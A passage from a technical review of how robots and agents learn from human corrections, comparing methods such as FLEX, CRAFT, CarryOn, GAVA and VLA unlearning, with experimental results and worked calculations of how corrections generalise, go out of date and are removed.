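The fridge makes this a small test of unwanted carryover. The scene description lists the stove, kettle and fridge as appliances, but only the stove and kettle as heat sources. A robot that had learned to avoid appliances would also avoid the fridge and could lose reward for it.

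In separate tests of each operation, GPT-4o made the wrong edit in 8.6% of cases for ADD, 5.7% for GENERALIZE and 3.8% for MASK. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. The scores are better than this rate would suggest, perhaps because the demonstrations can give an unneeded feature a weight close to zero.

In the next test, a simulated Franka arm carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball and received five corrections in sequence. After each correction, the researchers scored the robot on all five scenes, both earlier and later ones. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse with more corrections, partly because they picked up irrelevant features. This is good evidence that, with FLEX, corrections persist and transfer to objects the person hadn't yet mentioned.

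This is weaker evidence that FLEX found the right rule. In the paper's example coffee scene, the laptop and phone are listed as both metal and electronic, and the wooden bowl as neither, so a robot that avoided metal objects would have done just as well as one that avoided electronics. Adding a steel spoon would distinguish the two rules. GPT-4o could also generalise only to properties on these lists, which were short and included the right one. In a home, the robot would have to work out the properties itself.

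Twelve people then typed corrections in their own words while watching the simulated arm. They rated FLEX above ALGAE on understanding what they wanted (*p* = 0.006) and on not changing things they hadn't asked to change (*p* = 0.047). On the second measure, FLEX's lead over the method that only removes features was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.074). When the researchers combined these people's corrections with expert demonstrations from a physical Franka, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. So FLEX can handle ordinary wording, but no one in the study corrected a physical robot and saw it respond.

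The participants also worked towards a preference the researchers had assigned, and they could watch the ideal path. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which breaks down when a preference is personal or unusual. For example, a person whose phone is waterproof may have meant only the laptop. FLEX also doesn't account for how strongly a person feels, so "stay even further away" doesn't change any weight.

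### Leaving the robot alone

Another approach is to predict when an intervention will do harm and skip it. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a model that looks at the camera images and gives a frozen VLA short commands in place of the original instruction. They found useful commands by trying many rewordings on the robot and keeping the ones that raised its success rate. A second network predicts from the first camera images how much this steering will help. If the prediction is too low, the VLA gets the original instruction.

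They set the threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction, using cases in which steering had made things worse. Suppose there are 20 such cases, sorted from the lowest predicted benefit to the highest, and the threshold is the 19th prediction. A new harmful case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of 21, so it has at most a 2 in 21 chance, or 9.5%, of exceeding the threshold.

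With a threshold of zero, the system intervened in 38.9% of harmful cases in simulation and 61.1% on a real arm. The calibrated threshold reduced these figures to 9.3% and 2.2%, while the share of helpful cases in which it intervened hardly changed. One task was to put a bowl on a microwave and close the door. With a reworded instruction, the VLA succeeded 66.7% of the time alone, 46.7% with the zero threshold and 70.0% with the calibrated one. A check like this could have helped with Kwon and colleagues' replayed push, which caused more failures than it prevented on a similar task.

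The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In a very different kitchen, the second network could be wrong with high confidence. Jeong and colleagues also had a model produce all the commands, so their results concern when to intervene, not how well a robot learns from people.

### Choosing a remedy for robots

Counterexamples are easy to produce for C3PO because they are text. A robot would need scenes instead, such as coffee next to a spoon, a book or an empty laptop bag. Someone would have to build or simulate these scenes, but wouldn't have to demonstrate anything in them, since the old policy can supply its own actions. Replaying old training data, which worked best against forgetting in Karli and Fitzgerald's experiments, serves the same purpose as C3PO's unrelated prompts. But it doesn't supply similar scenes where the correction shouldn't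 apply, and those are where it is most likely to spread. If the robot starts avoiding spoons, nobody can find that rule by reading its weights.

With FLEX, a person can read that the robot now keeps coffee away from electronics, and can object, which is a considerable advantage in a home. But FLEX needs a planner with an explicit reward, which VLAs such as π0.5 don't have, and a correction like "wiggle it a bit" seems hard to express as a feature. A wrong generalisation also affects every later scene.

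Jeong and colleagues' threshold comes from measured results, so it can catch harm that a language model would not have predicted. Measuring those results takes many attempts. On the real arm, the search for good commands tried 16 rewordings ten times each, then tried each of the best eight 20 more times, for a total of 320 attempts per task. The threshold also depends on what counts as success. If the task is to put a glass on the table, a robot that sets it down beside a laptop has succeeded, and the measurement would record no harm. Abstaining also has a drawback, because the robot goes back to the behaviour that somebody corrected. That may be acceptable if the correction was about a clumsy grasp, but not if it was about carrying coffee over a laptop.

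For preferences like the one about the laptop, FLEX's readable rule seems the best starting point, with near-miss scenes to test it before the robot relies on it. GPT-4o must still infer from a single remark how broadly the rule should apply, whereas Zhang and colleagues' CRAFT uses a person's later yes-or-no judgments to choose between possible rules.

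## Deciding how far a correction reaches: CRAFT

CRAFT (Contextual Requirement Adaptation with Frozen Tools) tracks many possible rules at once, instead of settling on one after each remark as FLEX does. The "frozen tools" are the robot's physical skills, which stay the same while the robot updates its estimate of what people will accept.

In the example of the rejected drink, "Not there" could mean that the household wants glasses kept away from the laptop or away from the table's edge. Once somebody moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the laptop rule allows the original spot but not the middle, and the edge rule does the reverse.

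Physical corrections are ambiguous in the same way. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also takes it away from the table's edge and changes its path and posture. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues call such side effects "unintended corrections". Their robot limits them by assuming that the person means to change one feature at a time. This assumption would keep a robot from learning both rules about the glass, but the robot would still have to pick one.

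### Learning from yes or no

Zhang and colleagues reduce the conversation to yes-or-no verdicts. For each job, the robot gets a camera image with depth information and a short menu of actions, such as moving a particular object. It carries out one action or none. If it completes the action, it learns whether that action was acceptable, but nothing about the others. It gets no verdict if the movement fails, so it doesn't treat a dropped glass as evidence about where glasses belong.

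The robot earns 1 point for an acceptable action, loses 1 for an unacceptable one, and gets 0 if it does not act or the movement fails. It therefore loses points if it applies a "no" too narrowly and misses chances to earn them if it applies the "no" too broadly.

### Three ways to predict a verdict

CRAFT's scope ladder determines how far a verdict reaches. It uses three predictors to estimate the probability that the person will accept each action on the menu.

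The memory predictor looks up earlier scenes in which the robot received a verdict on the same action. It takes a vote among the three most similar scenes, with closer matches counting for more.

The rule predictor uses a list of about 1,800 explicit rules for each site. A rule might be to choose the leftmost object, or a target with no movable object within 8 centimetres. Other rules apply one rule when a certain object is present and another when it isn't. This follows the approach of *A rational analysis of rule-based concept learning* (2008), in which Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues modelled how people generalize as probabilistic inference over a language of logical rules.

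The third predictor is a linear learner, which adds up weighted facts about the scene, such as colours and positions. It can fit some preferences that no rule on the list expresses. This matters because learning from a correction about something the robot has no concept of can change its estimates of unrelated preferences, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues showed for physical corrections in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020).

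### Updating the rules

Each rule *h* has a weight *w*ₕ, and the weights add up to 1. After a verdict, the software computes

*w*ₕ ← *w*ₕ*ℓ*ₕ / Σ *w*ₖ*ℓ*ₖ, summed over all the rules *k*,

where *ℓ* is 0.95 for a rule that agrees with the verdict and 0.05 for one that doesn't. The 0.05 allows for noise, such as an error in where the software thinks an object is.

Take the laptop rule and the edge rule alone, each with a weight of 0.5. Both predict the first "no", so the laptop rule's new weight is

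(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5,

and the rules stay tied. Then someone moves the laptop, the robot tries the original spot again, and the person accepts it. Only the laptop rule predicted that, so its weight becomes

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95,

and the edge rule's falls to 0.05. A second verdict of this kind would bring the laptop rule above 0.99, whereas a contradictory one would return the two rules almost to a tie.

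Before each new job, the software also moves every weight 0.2% of the way back to its starting value, which turns 0.95 and 0.05 into about 0.949 and 0.051. This forgetting step comes from *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998), which studies how to follow the best of several predictors when the best one changes over time.

### Acting or asking

The robot gets the informative verdict only if it tries the disputed spot or asks about it. It normally takes the action with the highest probability and holds off if that probability is below 0.5. In versions that can ask, it asks when the highest probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. It can ask at most three questions per stream (a series of jobs at one site). Each question deducts half a point and reveals the verdict on every action in the current scene.

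While the laptop and edge rules are tied, each spot has a probability of 0.5, so acting earns an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 points. If one of the two spots is acceptable, asking earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, and the answer also helps tell the rules apart for later jobs. At a probability of 0.75, acting also earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average, so the upper limit is about where asking stops scoring higher than acting within a single job.

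### Combining the predictors

In most scenes, the ladder takes a weighted average of the three predictions. The rules start with a weight of 0.6 and the other two predictors with 0.2 each. After every verdict, the software multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it had given that verdict, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the rules had given the first verdict a probability of 0.9 and memory had given it 0.5. The linear learner got it wrong, which always counts as 0.25. The products are 0.54, 0.10 and 0.05, so the new shares are about 78% for the rules, 14% for memory and 7% for the linear learner.

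These shares depend on the whole stream, so rules that have done well on new scenes can outweigh memory even for a scene the robot has already received a verdict on. This is harmful when the software has misread the scene, because the rules depend on facts such as colour and position. The ladder therefore has a gate that uses memory alone if the robot has received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene.

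The idea of predictors with their own area of expertise comes from *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, by Freund, Schapire and colleagues. One example is a predictor that guesses a news article's topic only when a certain word appears in it. Their method averages all the predictors that apply, whereas the ladder's gate lets memory override the others.

### Results against memory alone

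Zhang and colleagues pre-registered their main study, fixing the code, analysis and success criteria before collecting any data. The study covered 150 new simulated sites with 40 jobs each. At each site, the robot received a verdict on every action in the first four jobs and was scored on the other 36. Every scene was new in one version of the study, while about 62% of jobs in the other repeated an earlier scene. The software processed rendered images and chose actions, but no simulated robot carried them out.

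The hidden rules came from the same families as the rules on the ladder's list, which could have made the test too easy. Before each stream, the researchers therefore removed the true rule's whole family from the list.

The comparison method was a correction memory that used the same image features but no rules. The table gives the average score per job and the number of wrong actions per 100 jobs.

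| Method | Score, new scenes | Score, repeated scenes | Wrong actions, new scenes | Wrong actions, repeated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.490 | 0.597 | 15.1 | 9.4 |
| Ladder | 0.564 | 0.650 | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Memory with questions | 0.532 | 0.651 | 13.0 | 7.1 |
| Ladder with questions | 0.583 | 0.681 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| True rule known | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0 | 0 |

The study met all four of its criteria. Without questions, the ladder led by 0.074 points per job on new scenes (95% interval 0.042 to 0.108) and by 0.052 on repeated ones (0.027 to 0.079). Over 36 jobs, the lead on new scenes adds up to between two and three points, which come from one or two more acceptable actions and about one fewer mistake. When questions were allowed, the ladder asked 1.65 per stream on new scenes, compared with 2.79 for memory.

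Even a robot that knew the true rule scored only 0.864 on new scenes, which implies that about five of the 36 scenes had no acceptable action. Without questions, the ladder did not act in nearly seven. It therefore refused about two jobs per stream that it could have done, and it also made four or five mistakes.

When the ladder's list could not express the hidden rule at all, the ladder's lead shrank to 0.022 points. In a similar test on new scenes, the ladder scored 0.263 and memory scored 0.231, while a robot that knew the rule scored 0.478.

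### What each part contributes

A separate study on another 150 sites compared the ladder with partial versions of it. None of them could ask questions.

| Version | New scenes | Repeated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.492 | 0.653 |
| Linear learner alone | 0.509 | 0.562 |
| Rules and linear learner | 0.551 | 0.621 |
| All three, averaged | 0.565 | 0.656 |
| All three, with the gate | 0.573 | 0.699 |

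On new scenes, most of the gain over memory came from the rules. On repeated scenes, the rules and linear learner did worse than memory alone, and averaging them with memory only matched it. The ladder's lead on repeated scenes came from the gate. Zhang and colleagues made several of these comparisons after seeing the data, so they are weaker evidence than the main result. They added the gate after earlier versions without it missed their preset criteria.

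Tenenbaum argued in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that generalizing by rule and generalizing by similarity to examples are both special cases of one kind of probabilistic inference. In these results, having two separate mechanisms helped because each made up for some of the other's mistakes.

Better vision would help more than any of these parts. Giving the rules and linear learner the true facts about each scene raised their score on new scenes from 0.551 to 0.682, a larger gain than the ladder's lead over memory. The software typically misplaced objects by about 4 centimetres, which is a large error when a rule depends on whether anything is within 8 centimetres.

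In smaller exploratory tests, Zhang and colleagues also had language models write the rules. An eight-billion-parameter model mostly wrote rules that were too narrow and scored 0.235 points below an ungated version of the ladder on new scenes. A much stronger model did better. On streams whose rules the ladder's list could not express, it beat their learner on two and tied on one.

### Against language-model agents

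The researchers then ran the ladder in a robot simulation, where movements could fail. A humanoid robot with a fixed base had to push the correct object from three or four coloured blocks and cups. The hidden requirement might be to choose the leftmost object. The researchers tested each method on six streams, each with 20 scored jobs. In three streams, the requirement changed without notice halfway through the scored jobs.

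The competing methods all used GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says it nearly matches the company's flagship model on coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price.

- The researchers' own agent received similar past examples and a record of its experience, and kept notes that it could rewrite.
- The DROC adaptation distilled verdicts into written constraints, selected the relevant ones and planned with those alone. It could add constraints but not delete them.
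- The CarryOn adaptation used the memory of CarryOn, a system that keeps editable notes about the user and the scene alongside a frozen VLA.

A job counts as accepted if the robot chose an acceptable object and pushed it successfully. The wrong actions include attempts that then failed physically.

| Method | Accepted jobs (of 120) | Questions | Wrong actions | Accepted after a change (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
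| First set: ladder | 96 | 6 | 13 | 21 |
| First set: language-model agent | 94 | 11 | 9 | 23 |
| First set: DROC adaptation | 93 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Second set: ladder | 96 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Second set: CarryOn adaptation | 90 | 17 | 9 | 22 |

The ladder asked the fewest questions in both sets, but it took more wrong actions than the agent and the CarryOn adaptation. After changes, it took nine wrong actions in each set, compared with four for the agent and five for the CarryOn adaptation.

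Which method scores higher depends on the penalties for questions and mistakes. Subtracting one point for each completed wrong action and half a point for each question gives the ladder 81 points and the agent 80.5. The agent scores higher if the penalty for a question is below 0.4 points, or if it stays at half a point and the penalty for a wrong action is above 1.125 points. Spilling a glass of water on a laptop probably does far more harm than placing the glass well does good, so the agent would be the better choice for requirements meant to prevent accidents like that.

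The agent also lost seven jobs, and the CarryOn adaptation lost nine, because the language model took longer than the 60 seconds allowed. These timeouts alone could explain why both systems completed fewer jobs. Speed is still an advantage of the ladder, which finished its 120 jobs in 11 minutes, compared with 72 minutes for the agent.

Six streams per set are too few to rank the methods, and Zhang and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. The test of DROC is the weakest, because the researchers reused the first set of streams after seeing the other methods' results on them, and they removed the spoken corrections that DROC's language model would normally distil. On streams where the requirement stayed the same, the DROC adaptation did as well as the others, with 52 of 60 jobs accepted against 51 for the ladder and 49 for the agent.

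### When the requirement changes

The two-rule example helps explain why the ladder is slow to adapt. Suppose the laptop rule has predicted every verdict for a long time. Because of the forgetting step, the edge rule still has a weight of about 0.001 at the start of each job. If the household starts to care about the edge instead, three verdicts against the laptop rule would raise the edge rule's weight to about 0.02, then 0.29, then 0.88. The robot could make two or three mistakes before switching to the edge rule. With about 1,800 rules sharing the restored weight, the right one may start with a much lower weight.

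An earlier demonstration went wrong in this way. A simulated robot arm had to put a bowl on a white plate for six jobs and on a blue one for the next six. It completed five of the first six jobs and chose the correct plate each time. After the change, it put the bowl on the white plate three times, and the other three attempts failed because the software could not find the bowl. The robot had asked one question on the first job, but it asked none after the change because its confidence in the white plate fell only to about 0.84, and it would ask only below 0.75.

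The gate can add to the problem by relying on an old "yes". In the main study, when scenes repeated, the ladder without questions scored 0.298 after a change, slightly below the 0.317 that memory alone scored. Zhang and colleagues tried having a "no" to an action delete earlier approvals of it in scenes with the same perceived facts, but this closed only about 5% of the gap to a robot that knew the new rule. In the first set of robot simulations, old memories accounted for just one of the wrong actions after a change.

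The agent and the CarryOn adaptation may have done better after changes than the DROC adaptation because they could rewrite what they had stored. The DROC adaptation used the same language model but could only add constraints. This is only weak evidence, since the streams differed and some of the old and new requirements allowed the same object, so a robot could succeed after a change without having learned the new requirement.

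### What yes and no leave out

CRAFT was tested only in simulation, with requirements that the researchers generated or specified and feedback that was always correct. The robot received a "yes" after every acceptable action it completed. People at home mostly say nothing when a robot puts a glass in a good place, and they also say nothing when they haven't noticed that it's in a bad one. CRAFT would have to learn from less feedback or risk treating silence as approval.

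The experiments also leave out most of what a spoken correction would convey. Someone who says "Not there, that's too close to my laptop" gives the reason immediately, while CRAFT has to infer it from later verdicts. CRAFT could use both by letting the words set the starting weights. If a language model gave the laptop rule a weight of 0.9 and the edge rule 0.1, one verdict in favour of the edge rule would lower the laptop rule's weight to 0.32, so a misreading would be easy to correct. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from adding the eight-billion-parameter model's rules to the ladder, but that model was given only verdicts.

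In *Pack It My Way*, Kotapati, Gao and Lin (2026) tested spoken corrections with 12 people and a real robot arm. The robot placed an object in a container that already held two others, and the person corrected it with a command such as "3 cm from the fragile object" or "Group it with Object 2". The software stored the correction as a direction and distance from a reference object. The researchers then rearranged the two other objects, and the robot placed its object again without further help.

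Stored corrections about protecting a fragile object or packing tightly worked in the new layout. Placement quality did not change significantly for fragile objects, and it improved for tight packing. Corrections about grouping related objects carried over significantly worse. They were stored as a fixed distance in a fixed direction, which is a poor record of "these belong together", so the storage format limited how well they could transfer. Participants also chose from a card of permitted commands, which removed much of the ambiguity of ordinary speech.

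Ngui and colleagues resolve the laptop ambiguity by having the person move the laptop instead of correcting the robot. Their system, FERRET, replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person edits a virtual scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If only the laptop has moved, its original position must have made the motion unacceptable. In a test with a harmless cup beside the laptop, none of their models could identify which object mattered from corrections to the arm. From edits to the scene, one model learned to avoid the laptop and not the cup. Ngui and colleagues produced all the edits themselves, so it is not yet known how well other people would do this.

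Moving the laptop immediately gives the robot the contrast that it would get only later with CRAFT. CRAFT's questions cover only the actions available in the present scene, so the robot can't ask, "Would this spot be all right if the laptop weren't here?", even though a person could answer in one word.

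## Corrections that go out of date or were wrong

In one of DROC's tests, the robot learned from a correction that the white shelf was full, and later used that lesson to choose a place for a DVD. If somebody clears the shelf the next day, the lesson becomes false, and a robot that remembers it will keep acting on it. The lesson would have been wrong from the start if the person had misjudged the shelf.

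An outdated memory can be worse than no memory. *TEPA* (2026) reports a test in which users of language agents reversed their earlier preferences and gave new feedback in the current session. After a full reversal, agents that only added entries to their memory succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for agents with no memory. The agents without memory had only the new feedback to follow, while the others kept retrieving the old preference because it still matched the topic.

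### How CarryOn revises its entries

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose memory changes with what people tell it and what it sees. A vision-language model acts as the planner and sends short instructions to a frozen VLA. The planner receives two kinds of notes with each request. User memory has one file per person, with lines such as "diet: vegetarian". Scene memory has one section per place, which can record, for example, that a carrot is in the frying pan under the pink lid.

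The planner can add a preference to a user's file as soon as the user states it. After each plan finishes, a language model also checks the conversation for anything the planner missed. Both have instructions to keep only what will still be true in later sessions, so "I don't want meat today" should not be saved.

Each line has a key, such as "diet", and a new value for that key overwrites the old one. If a new preference makes a line under another key obsolete, the planner has to delete that line separately. For example, if a person's file has both a vegetarian diet and a ban on ham, changing the diet leaves the ban in place unless the planner also deletes it.

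Scene memory has a stricter safeguard. When the robot uncovers something, the software rejects the planner's next plan unless it includes an update to the scene record. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the software doesn't check whether the update is correct.

The planner's prompt also has a rule that a scene entry "licenses the look, not the grab". The robot may lift the pink lid because its notes place a carrot there, but it has to see the carrot before planning to pick it up. In a demonstration, the robot found meat under the lid instead, replaced the entry and declined to serve the vegetarian user. An outdated scene entry should therefore lead to little more than an unnecessary look. The rule doesn't protect against outdated preferences, because the robot can't see whether somebody is still a vegetarian.

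### Testing the revisions

Wang and colleagues tested the memory on a real robot arm by counting how many of the planner's subtasks were correct, whether or not the robot completed them.

| Task | Condition | Correct subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Making a sandwich | Recipe in the request | 24 of 24 |
| | Preference from an earlier conversation | 24 of 24 |
| | Preference revised in a later conversation | 20 of 24 |
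| Finding a covered ingredient | Location in memory | 12 of 12 |
| | No memory | 8 of 10 |
| | Outdated location in memory | 9 of 12 |
| Packing for an activity | User's habits in memory | 16 of 16 |
| | No habits in memory | 16 of 20 |
| | Two users' habits in memory | 16 of 18 |

The sandwich result, 20 of 24 subtasks correct, is weaker evidence of revision than it seems. In the paper's example, the user stops being a vegetarian, and the plan changes from toast, lettuce and toast to toast, ham, lettuce and toast. Only the ham depends on the revision. If the other revisions were similar, a robot that ignored every revision would still have got three of every four subtasks right, or 18 of 24. The researchers don't report which four subtasks were wrong, or how they counted a missing ingredient.

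With an outdated location in memory, the robot found ingredients about as well as it did with no memory, though there were too few trials to detect a small difference. A larger test in simulation moved objects but left their old locations in memory. The planner recorded the new location and removed the old one in 76 of 88 trials when the request named the object, and in 77 of 88 when it used a photograph. On the next request, it chose the right place in 83 of the named-object trials and 85 of the photograph trials. So in at least seven named-object trials and eight photograph trials, it chose correctly although its record was still wrong or incomplete. A leftover entry could still mislead the robot later, and a test that checked only the robot's behaviour would miss it.

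In the packing test, two people had different homes and habits, and the robot also looked up the weather. The robot made two errors with both people's profiles in memory, but it is unclear whether it mixed up the profiles. CarryOn gives the planner every user's file and relies on an instruction to use only the facts about the person making the request. Under its rules, a speaker who gives their name remains the current user until someone else gives theirs. A visitor who asks for coffee without giving a name could therefore get it made to the previous speaker's preferences.

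Even so, the adapted CarryOn memory's results in CRAFT's simulations suggest that being able to rewrite entries is useful.

### When an old routine returns

Overwriting an entry works well if the change is permanent. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) tested temporary changes. Their simulated robot had to find objects in households where one resident fell ill for ten days, recovered, and fell ill again eight days later. During the illness, a glass that was usually in the kitchen was more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand. Nobody told the robot about the illness, so it had to learn from what it saw, and it could look in up to three rooms per question.

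One method used no language model and kept a list of every room where the robot had seen an object, most recent first. The others gave a language model its own written summaries, the raw record of sightings, or both. The table shows how often each method's first room was right in ten households over 31 days. The drops, in percentage points, come from a separate 50-day run with three households. They cover objects that changed rooms, on the first day of each illness.

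| What the robot kept | First room right | Drop, first illness | Drop, second illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings and summaries | 85.6% | 57 | 29 |
| Sightings only | 85.2% | 47 | 25 |
| List of rooms | 82.1% | 59 | 31 |
| Summaries with conditions | 77.0% | 51 | 48 |
| Summaries revised by nightly reflection | 76.0% | 66 | 63 |

Adding summaries to the sightings made no measurable difference. When the illness returned, the methods that kept sightings lost about half as much accuracy as the first time, while those with only summaries did almost as badly as before. To check whether the old sightings were responsible, the researchers reran the test without storing anything from the first illness. The accuracy of the list of rooms then fell by 61 points in the second illness, instead of 31. The other two methods seemed to lose part of their advantage, but each household had only 4 to 11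 questions that day, so those changes could be noise.

The record of old sightings seems to have helped because the robot could also revise its list of rooms during the day. When the robot kept the record but updated the list only at night, its performance dropped 41 points in the first illness and 47 in the second.

The summaries recorded where objects had gone but not why. A week after the first recovery, 426 of the language models' notes placed an object where it had been during the illness. Most of these gave a time of day or "always" as the condition, and none mentioned sickness.

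In another experiment, the researchers told the model in one sentence that a resident was ill and staying at home. The model wrote down which rooms the resident's belongings would move to, and answered 47 of 59 questions correctly the next day. But in seven of eight runs, a later nightly update dropped the illness from the notes. In one run this happened the following night, after the robot had seen the resident in the office once.

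These experiments concern observed routines, so any lesson for corrections is an inference. If someone says, "Leave my laptop by the bed while I'm ill", a summary could drop "while I'm ill", as MEMO's merged entries might. If the robot also overwrote the laptop's usual place, it would not know where to return the laptop after the person got better. Keeping the original sentence and its date beside the summary would let the robot retrieve both the condition and the usual place.

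The robot would then need to decide separately what to store and what to use. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) gives the example of a record of someone's old job, which is misleading if the question is about their present employer but correct if it is about the previous one. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every version of an entry, marks the current one, and retrieves older ones only on request. Storage space is unlikely to be a problem, since the sightings in Wang and Srivastava's study took up less than 75 kilobytes a day.

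### Checking whether a correction is true

A person may also correct a robot that was right. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents GAVA, a system that treats a factual correction as a claim to check. GAVA can accept the claim, reject it, inspect the place in question, or ask the speaker.

GAVA first compares the claim with what the agent has already observed. If the observations settle the matter, it accepts or rejects the claim immediately. Otherwise it estimates the probability *π* that the claim is true and compares the expected losses:

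- accepting: (1 − *π*) × the cost of believing a false claim
- rejecting: *π* × the cost of dismissing a true one

It inspects or asks if that would cost less than either of these.

In one example, the agent has to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the speaker claims that it is at cabinet 2. With *π* = 0.5 and a loss of 1 for either error, accepting and rejecting the claim each have an expected loss of 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for inspecting, so the agent goes to the cabinet. The cabinet is closed, so the agent opens it and finds only a glass bottle and a plate. GAVA therefore rejects the claim. If *π* had been 0.95, accepting would have had an expected loss of 0.05, and the agent would have accepted the claim without inspecting the cabinet.

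Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text. They created 972 claims about object locations, half of them true. GAVA judged all of them correctly, and so did a version that always inspected. Accepting every claim gave the right answer half the time. GAVA's perfect score mainly confirms that the setup works, because inspecting a place in ALFWorld gives a complete and accurate list of what is there.

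It is harder to decide when inspection is worth the effort. In further tests, the researchers estimated *π* from where objects usually were in the training tasks. Compared with assuming *π* = 0.5, this saved the equivalent of about half an action per task but led to 4 errors in 340 cases in the first set and 4 in 308 in the second. In the second set, relying on the estimate without inspecting or asking produced 32 errors. But GAVA had no clear advantage over a version that could ask the speaker but not inspect. The agent completed every task with every method, so wrong beliefs only added steps.

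No people or robots took part, and the researchers supplied each claim in a form the software could use directly. Inspection also works only for facts about the world. GAVA's approach could test "The white shelf is full", but the robot would have to ask the person to check "I don't eat meat".

GAVA checks claims before the agent acts on them, but its experiments didn't include a lasting memory. Checking should matter more when a robot stores the claim, because one false entry can cause several mistakes. If the robot will use a claim *n* times before anyone notices an error, the expected loss from accepting it is *n* × (1 − *π*) × the loss per mistake, where *π* is the probability that the claim is true. With *π* = 0.95 and a loss of 1 per mistake, the expected loss is 0.05 for one use and 0.15 for three, so an inspection with a loss of 0.10 is worthwhile only for three uses. If the claim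 is about where a saltshaker is, the inspection confirms only its current location, so the entry may still need revising later.

### Removing a stored entry

Deleting a line from a text file may leave the same information elsewhere. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, gave text agents 135 requests to forget something. None of the six memory systems tested fully satisfied more than 1.5% of the requests. The systems either left information that simple attempts could extract or deleted far more than the user had asked.

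That standard is stricter than a robot's owner usually needs. Someone who takes back a correction mostly wants the robot to stop acting on it, and won't mind if a determined questioner could reconstruct it. *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of forgetting for secrets that users had told an assistant. Deleting the messages that stated a secret lowered the assistant's success at answering questions about it by 12 to 50 percentage points. But given the related records that remained, the model could still work out the secret 85% to 99% of the time.

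Copies that survive deletion are a more serious problem for robots. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) points out that agents write new memories from old ones, so details of a deleted message can survive in later summaries. MEMO would probably have this problem too, because deleting a mistaken remark about a toaster door would not remove its effect on the merged advice or the code template. To remove it, the software would have to record which remarks contributed to each entry, then rebuild the affected entries without that remark.

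### Removing a correction from the weights

Retraining with OLAF leaves no entry to delete, so the most reliable way to undo a bad correction would be to remove the relabeled examples from the training data and retrain from scratch. For Yell At Your Robot, someone would also have to find every repetition of the unwanted command.

Researchers use unlearning to try to remove behaviour from a VLA without retraining it from scratch. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) uses three sets of examples: behaviour to remove, behaviour to keep, and similar cases that should stay unchanged. A simpler method that only trains the policy away from the unwanted actions reduced safety violations to 5%, but task success was 40%. VLA-Forget had the same violation rate and 78% task success.

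The removal was not complete. When Ranjan and Polyzou stored the weights at lower precision, as engineers often do to fit a model on a robot's computer, violations rose from 5% to 8%. They do not guarantee erasure, and they warn that repeated requests could make the policy less stable. They tested the method on behaviours from the policy's training data, so it is unknown how well it would remove a single spoken correction.

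Studies of text models also give reasons for caution. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes recovering a fact from a model after researchers had edited its weights to replace that fact. The recovery used a trained input and did not change the weights again, so the old fact was still there. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), Jiang, Chen and colleagues tried to undo some edits and keep others. In one test on GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, answers for the edits they meant to keep stayed the same 74% of the time. By analogy, undoing one correction to a robot could disturb others, though neither study tested this.

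Storing each spoken correction in its own adapter, as C3PO does with feedback on text, may avoid much of this difficulty. But removing an adapter would be harder if the robot's developers had merged it into the main weights or trained later corrections with it in place.
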